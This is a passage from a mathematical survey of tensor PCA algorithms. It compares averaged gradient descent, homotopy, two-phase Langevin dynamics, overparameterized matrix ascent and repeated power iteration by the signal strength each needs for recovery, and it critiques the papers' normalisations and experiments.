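The success rates for the different sizes fall on one curve when plotted against the distance from this value, apart from small deviations at $N=30$. Between the smallest and largest sizes, $N^{1/4}$ grows by a factor of 2.9 and $N^{1/2}$ by a factor of 8.2, so the data clearly exclude $N^{1/2}$, the scaling of ordinary gradient descent. A logarithmic correction to $N^{1/4}$ would not be detectable in these data.

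The full version reaches the sphere at a lower loss and a larger overlap than the simplified one, but both end with the same accuracy. Only the first direction of the averaging seems to matter.

In both versions, most runs end either near the spike or with little overlap. In the full version, the product $\lambda m$ when $c$ reaches the sphere separates the two outcomes, and for large $N$ runs with $\lambda m$ above about 0.33 succeed. Biroli and colleagues compare this with 0.43, the value beyond which no spurious minima remain. But that figure uses an earlier paper's normalisation, and in the units of the simulated tensors it is 0.60. The information-theoretic threshold they quote, 2.955, becomes 1.21 in the same units. The descent therefore succeeds from well inside the band of spurious minima, further inside than their comparison suggests. Gradient flow in the matrix-tensor model behaves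 similarly.

Biroli and colleagues also tried small numbers of points, at $N=1{,}000$ and $\lambda=3$ with 180 tensors. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of 29% for one point, 81% for eight, and 91% in the infinite limit. Eight points do far better than the scaling argument suggests. One reason may be that the algorithm, as printed, draws new points at every step, so even a run with a single point averages over successive steps until $c$ reaches the sphere. In that case, the 29% does not measure plain gradient descent from a random start, although they label it that way.

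### The homotopy method

Anandkumar, Deng, Ge and Mobahi had used the same starting point for $k=3$ in 2017, for a different reason. A *homotopy* method first solves a heavily smoothed version of a problem, then follows the solution as the smoothing decreases. Smoothing the tensor objective by averaging over a large Gaussian displacement of $x$ leaves a dominant term proportional to $D\cdot x$, which is maximized on the sphere at the partial-trace direction. Their algorithm starts there, goes straight to the unsmoothed objective and runs power iteration. It is proved to succeed at the scale $N^{1/4}$, up to logarithmic factors, while Averaged Gradient Descent has no such proof.

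In simulations by Biroli and colleagues, power iteration and the simplified form of Averaged Gradient Descent perform about equally well on small tensors, but the latter does clearly better on larger ones. They attribute the gap to power iteration's infinite step size, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. If we treat the noise as newly drawn at each step, one step of power iteration on a symmetrised tensor turns a small overlap $m$ into about $\sqrt3\,\lambda m^2$, so the overlap grows only if $\lambda m$ exceeds $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$. When the iteration starts from the partial trace, this requires $\lambda>0.58\,N^{1/4}$, compared with the measured $0.37\,N^{1/4}$ for small steps. Both thresholds scale as $N^{1/4}$ and differ only in the constant.

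### Letting Langevin dynamics do the averaging

The partial trace uses the tensor directly, and the averaged gradient combines information from the whole sphere. It was an open question whether a process that only moves from point to point could do as well from a random start. Das and Schramm answer this question in their two papers for the sphere and for spikes with entries $\pm1$. On the sphere, their first algorithm has two phases.

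1. Run Langevin dynamics from a uniformly random point at a very high temperature, and record the time average of its position.
2. Rescale this average to the sphere and use it as the start of a second Langevin run, at a fixed low temperature.

At very high temperature the process is almost a pure random walk, and at any single moment its position tells us practically nothing about the spike. Its long-run average does. In equilibrium at inverse temperature $\beta_0$, the density is proportional to $e^{-\beta_0H(x)}$, which is close to $1-\beta_0H(x)$ when $\beta_0$ is tiny. Since the uniform average of $x$ is zero, the mean position is approximately

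$$-\beta_0\,\mathbb E[x\,H(x)],$$

with the expectation over the uniform distribution. Integration by parts on the sphere turns $\mathbb E[xH(x)]$ into the averaged gradient, up to a factor close to one. For $k=3$ the mean position is $3\beta_0D/N$, the partial trace again.

The precise theorem is as follows. Let $k\ge3$ be odd, fix $\beta>0$ for the second phase, and let $\lambda\ge C N^{(k-2)/4}$ for a large enough constant $C$ that depends on $\beta$ and $k$. Choose $\vartheta\in(0,1)$, and set $\beta_0$ to a small constant times $\lambda^{-1}N^{-(k-1)/2-\vartheta}$ and the length of the first phase to a large constant times

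$$N^{2k-2+4\vartheta}.$$

Then for any positive $\eta$ below both $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{k-2}4$, the second phase reaches an overlap of at least $1-N^{-\eta}$ in a time that does not grow with $N$, and keeps it for any time polynomial in $N$. The probability of failure is at most $\exp(-cN^{\min(1/2,\,1-2\eta)})$ for some constant $c>0$. The starting point is uniform on the whole sphere and does not need positive overlap, because the averaged gradient has the correct sign.

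### Why the first phase takes so long

For $k=3$ the first phase lasts about $N^4$ units of continuous time, which is $10^{16}$ at $N=10{,}000$. A computer would need many steps for each unit and would have to read the whole tensor at every step.

The run has to be long because the mean position it estimates is very close to zero. With $\lambda=20$ and constants omitted, $\beta_0$ is about $5\times10^{-6}$, and the mean position has length about $10^{-5}$ on a sphere of radius 100. The random walk's position becomes nearly independent of its earlier values in a time of order one, so the average over a run of length $T$ still contains a random vector of length about $\sqrt{N/T}$. Reducing this to $10^{-6}$, well below the length of the mean position, requires $T=10^{16}$. A higher $\beta_0$ would make the mean position larger, but the proof requires the neglected terms of order $\beta_0^2$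 to stay small even under a crude bound on the loss.

In Das and Schramm's paper on spikes with entries $\pm1$, the first phase takes about $N^{3k}$ operations, compared with $N^k$ for spectral methods. They believe this slowness is an artefact of the analysis and ask whether the running time could match that of spectral methods. For now, the first phase is in effect a very slow way to estimate an average that one can compute directly, so the theorem is useful for understanding local dynamics rather than as a practical algorithm.

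### One algorithm for both parities

The second algorithm also handles even $k$, where the time average of the position contains no information. It records the average of the $(N+1)\times(N+1)$ matrix $FF^\top$, where $F=(x,1)$. The upper-left $N\times N$ block of this matrix contains the average of $xx^\top$, and the last row and column contain the average of $x$. For even $k$, that block approximates the identity plus a small multiple of the averaged Hessian, while for odd $k$ the last row and column contain the averaged gradient. In both cases, the second phase starts from the first $N$ coordinates of the top eigenvector, rescaled to the sphere.

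The guarantee is the same for every $k\ge3$, with $|m|$ in place of $m$ when $k$ is even, but the first phase now takes about $N^{2k}$ units of time. The error in the average of $xx^\top$ is larger by a factor of $\sqrt N$, so $\beta_0$ must be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt N$, which increases the running time by a factor of $N^2$. For $k=3$ the total is about $N^6$, or $10^{24}$ at $N=10{,}000$, so the first algorithm is preferable for odd $k$.

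Das and Schramm note that a second, slowly moving vector could track the top eigenvector during the run, so the process would need to store only its current position and that vector. They did not analyse this version. Both algorithms use only the gradient of the loss, and Das and Schramm expect the approach to work for other problems with a hidden vector.

### Reverse planting

The main difficulty in the proof is that the second phase starts from a point that depends on the noise. A start computed from the noisy tensor might in principle lie next to a spurious minimum, where the push is much stronger than typical.

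None of this matters once the correlation exceeds a critical level of order $\lambda^{-1/(k-1)}$, because the signal then outweighs any push from the noise. The averaged start already reaches that level when $\lambda$ exceeds order $N^{(k-2)/4+1/(4k)}$. For $k=3$ this is $N^{1/3}$, or about 22 at $N=10{,}000$, so the hard cases are values of $\lambda$ between $N^{1/4}$ and $N^{1/3}$.

For these, Das and Schramm use an argument they call *reverse planting*.

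1. The noise in the averaged gradient comes only from the linear component of the noise landscape $H_0$. Because $H_0$ is Gaussian and isotropic, the rest of the landscape is independent of that component, and hence of the start.
2. Now imagine the same procedure on a tensor without a spike. It starts at the averaged gradient of the noise and runs Langevin dynamics on $H_0$. This run has no access to $v$, so relative to its whole path $v$ is a uniformly random direction, and the push along $v$ remains of order $N^{-1/2}$ throughout.
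3. A change of measure transfers this bound to the run with the spike. The transfer costs more the more signal the run has accumulated, so the proof uses it only until the overlap reaches the level at which the signal wins anyway.

The usual *planting* argument proves a statement for data with a planted signal and transfers it to pure noise. The reversed version resembles the proof of the recovery theorem for gradient flow, which also compares the real path with one that the noise alone would produce. Unlike that proof, it allows the starting point to be computed from the data.

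The full proof also applies a random rotation that carries the averaged gradient to a fixed point, so that the argument works for a fixed $v$ and an imperfect time average. For even $k$ none of this is needed, because the starting point already has an overlap of order one.

### What this means for gradient flow

Local dynamics can therefore reach the polynomial-time threshold from a random start. The theorems do not cover plain gradient flow from a random start, and they neither prove nor refute the conjecture that Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature fails below $N^{(k-2)/2}$. The algorithms avoid the conjectured obstacle by changing the temperature and by averaging.

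Das and Schramm believe that changing the temperature would not be enough. At the high temperatures of the first phase, the current position remains essentially uncorrelated with the spike, and only the average over the path shows information about it. Cooling from there amounts to starting at random. A proof that cooling alone fails would also settle the conjecture about a fixed temperature.

The second phase runs at a constant positive temperature, so the theorem does not directly cover replacing it with gradient flow. The last stage of the recovery proof for gradient flow works from any start at which the signal outweighs every possible push, so gradient flow from the exact averaged start succeeds for even $k$ down to a constant times $N^{(k-2)/4}$, and for odd $k$ down to a constant times $N^{(k-2)/4+1/(4k)}$. In the remaining window for odd $k$, the change of measure needs thermal noise,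 so a proof for gradient flow would have to replace that step. In the simulations with $k=3$, gradient descent with small steps succeeds from $0.37\,N^{1/4}$, which suggests that the flow succeeds in this window too.

When descent stalls on an order-3 tensor, a practical remedy is to average the tensor over its index orderings, compute the partial trace, rescale it to the sphere and restart the descent from there. If the measured constant holds at larger sizes, this should work at $N=10{,}000$ from about $\lambda=3.7$, close to the 4.9 at which unfolding should begin to work.

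### Descending in a larger space

Another way past the stall is to give the algorithm more variables than the hidden vector has entries. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (Ding, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector $x$ with an $N\times N$ matrix $X$ that is meant to approach $vv^\top$. For even $k$, the method maximises $\langle Y,X^{\otimes k/2}\rangle$ on a stream of independent tensors, taking one step per tensor with a normalisation that controls the size of $X$. The output is the top eigenvector of $X+X^\top$.

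The matrix $X$ starts at the identity, which contains no information about $v$ but has a cosine of $N^{-1/2}$ with $vv^\top$ whatever $v$ is. The objective has degree $k/2$ in $X$, so the signal drift at the start includes a factor of this cosine to the power $k/2-1$, compared with $k-1$ for a vector. Contracting the tensor with copies of the identity gives a partial trace, so for a symmetrised tensor the first step follows the averaged Hessian. For $k=4$ the objective is quadratic in $X$, and the method is essentially a streaming version of tensor unfolding.

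For odd $k$, the algorithm first contracts each tensor with one fixed random unit vector $u$, which leaves a tensor of even order $k-1$. This changes the spike's strength from $\lambda$ to $\lambda\,(u\cdot v)$, which is smaller in magnitude by a factor of about $\sqrt N$. Since the sign of $u\cdot v$ is unknown, two copies of the algorithm run in parallel, one for each sign.

Ding and colleagues prove recovery with constant probability when the number of samples times the squared signal strength of each reaches $N^{\lceil k/2\rceil}$, up to logarithms. They omit the factor $\sqrt N$ used here, so in our units their condition corresponds to a single tensor with $\lambda\sim N^{(\lceil k/2\rceil-1)/2}$.

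| Exponent of $N$ in the required $\lambda$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ | $k=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow, random start | 1/2 | 1 | 3/2 | 2 |
| Matrix ascent, no special start | (1/2) | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Polynomial-time threshold | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |

The entry for $k=3$ is in brackets because the theorems cover only $k\ge4$. Putting $k=3$ into the formula gives $N^2$ samples in their units, the same as for ordinary gradient methods. This is because contracting an order-3 tensor with a random vector leaves a matrix whose spike has strength about $\lambda/\sqrt N$. That strength must be of order one, so $\lambda$ must again reach $\sqrt N$. For odd $k\ge5$, using a partial trace instead of a random $u$ raises the overlap with $v$ to $N^{-1/4}$ and restores the polynomial-time threshold.

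Ding and colleagues prove that a gradient method on a suitable matrix objective can escape the stall without a start computed from the data. They present this as breaking the conjecture that gradient methods need $N^{k-1}$ samples, but that conjecture concerns dynamics with $N$ variables on the likelihood loss, and they change both the number of variables and the objective.

### Many long runs of power iteration

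*Selective Multiple Power Iteration* (Ouerfelli, Tamaazousti and Rivasseau, 2021) runs power iteration on the symmetrised tensor from more than $10N$ random starts, allows more than $10N$ steps for each, and keeps the result with the highest likelihood. A run may stop early only if its current position agrees with its position on the order of $N$ steps earlier, since agreement between consecutive steps can be misleading. The researchers consider large steps essential because they believe such steps let the iteration avoid spurious minima, and they argue that the noise itself helps it move towards the signal.

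They tested $k=3$ with $N=100$, 200 and 400 and $\lambda$ between 1.2 and 2.2, using 50 tensors per setting. Over this range they found a threshold that does not grow with $N$ and an accuracy close to the theoretical optimum, and they report similar results at $N=1{,}000$. If this held for large $N$, it would close the gap between what is possible in principle and what fast algorithms achieve.

Ouerfelli and colleagues defend the small sizes on the grounds that other algorithms already show their asymptotic behaviour there. But many restarts can achieve more at small $N$ than at large $N$. At $N=400$ the method uses at least 4,000 starts, against an estimated 200 spurious minima, so it can visit most of the minima and pick the best point. The estimated number of minima stays below $10N$ until about $N=670$, but at $N=1{,}000$ it is about 500,000, against 10,000 starts. Success at that size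 is harder to explain by exhaustive search alone, though the runs need not visit every minimum to find the spike.

The tested signals are also not far below the polynomial-time scale. Averaged Gradient Descent needs $\lambda\approx0.37\,N^{1/4}$, using its measured constant, which is about 1.2 at $N=100$, 1.7 at $N=400$ and 2.1 at $N=1{,}000$. Distinguishing a constant threshold from one that grows like $N^{1/4}$ would require experiments at fixed $\lambda$ in several thousand dimensions, where $10N$ starts are few compared with the number of minima. At $N=4{,}000$, Averaged Gradient Descent would need $\lambda\approx2.9$, and there would be 40,000 starts for an estimated $10^{23}$ spurious minima. Success there at $\lambda=1.5$ would be strong evidence for the claim, though the tensor would take 256 gigabytes in single precision.
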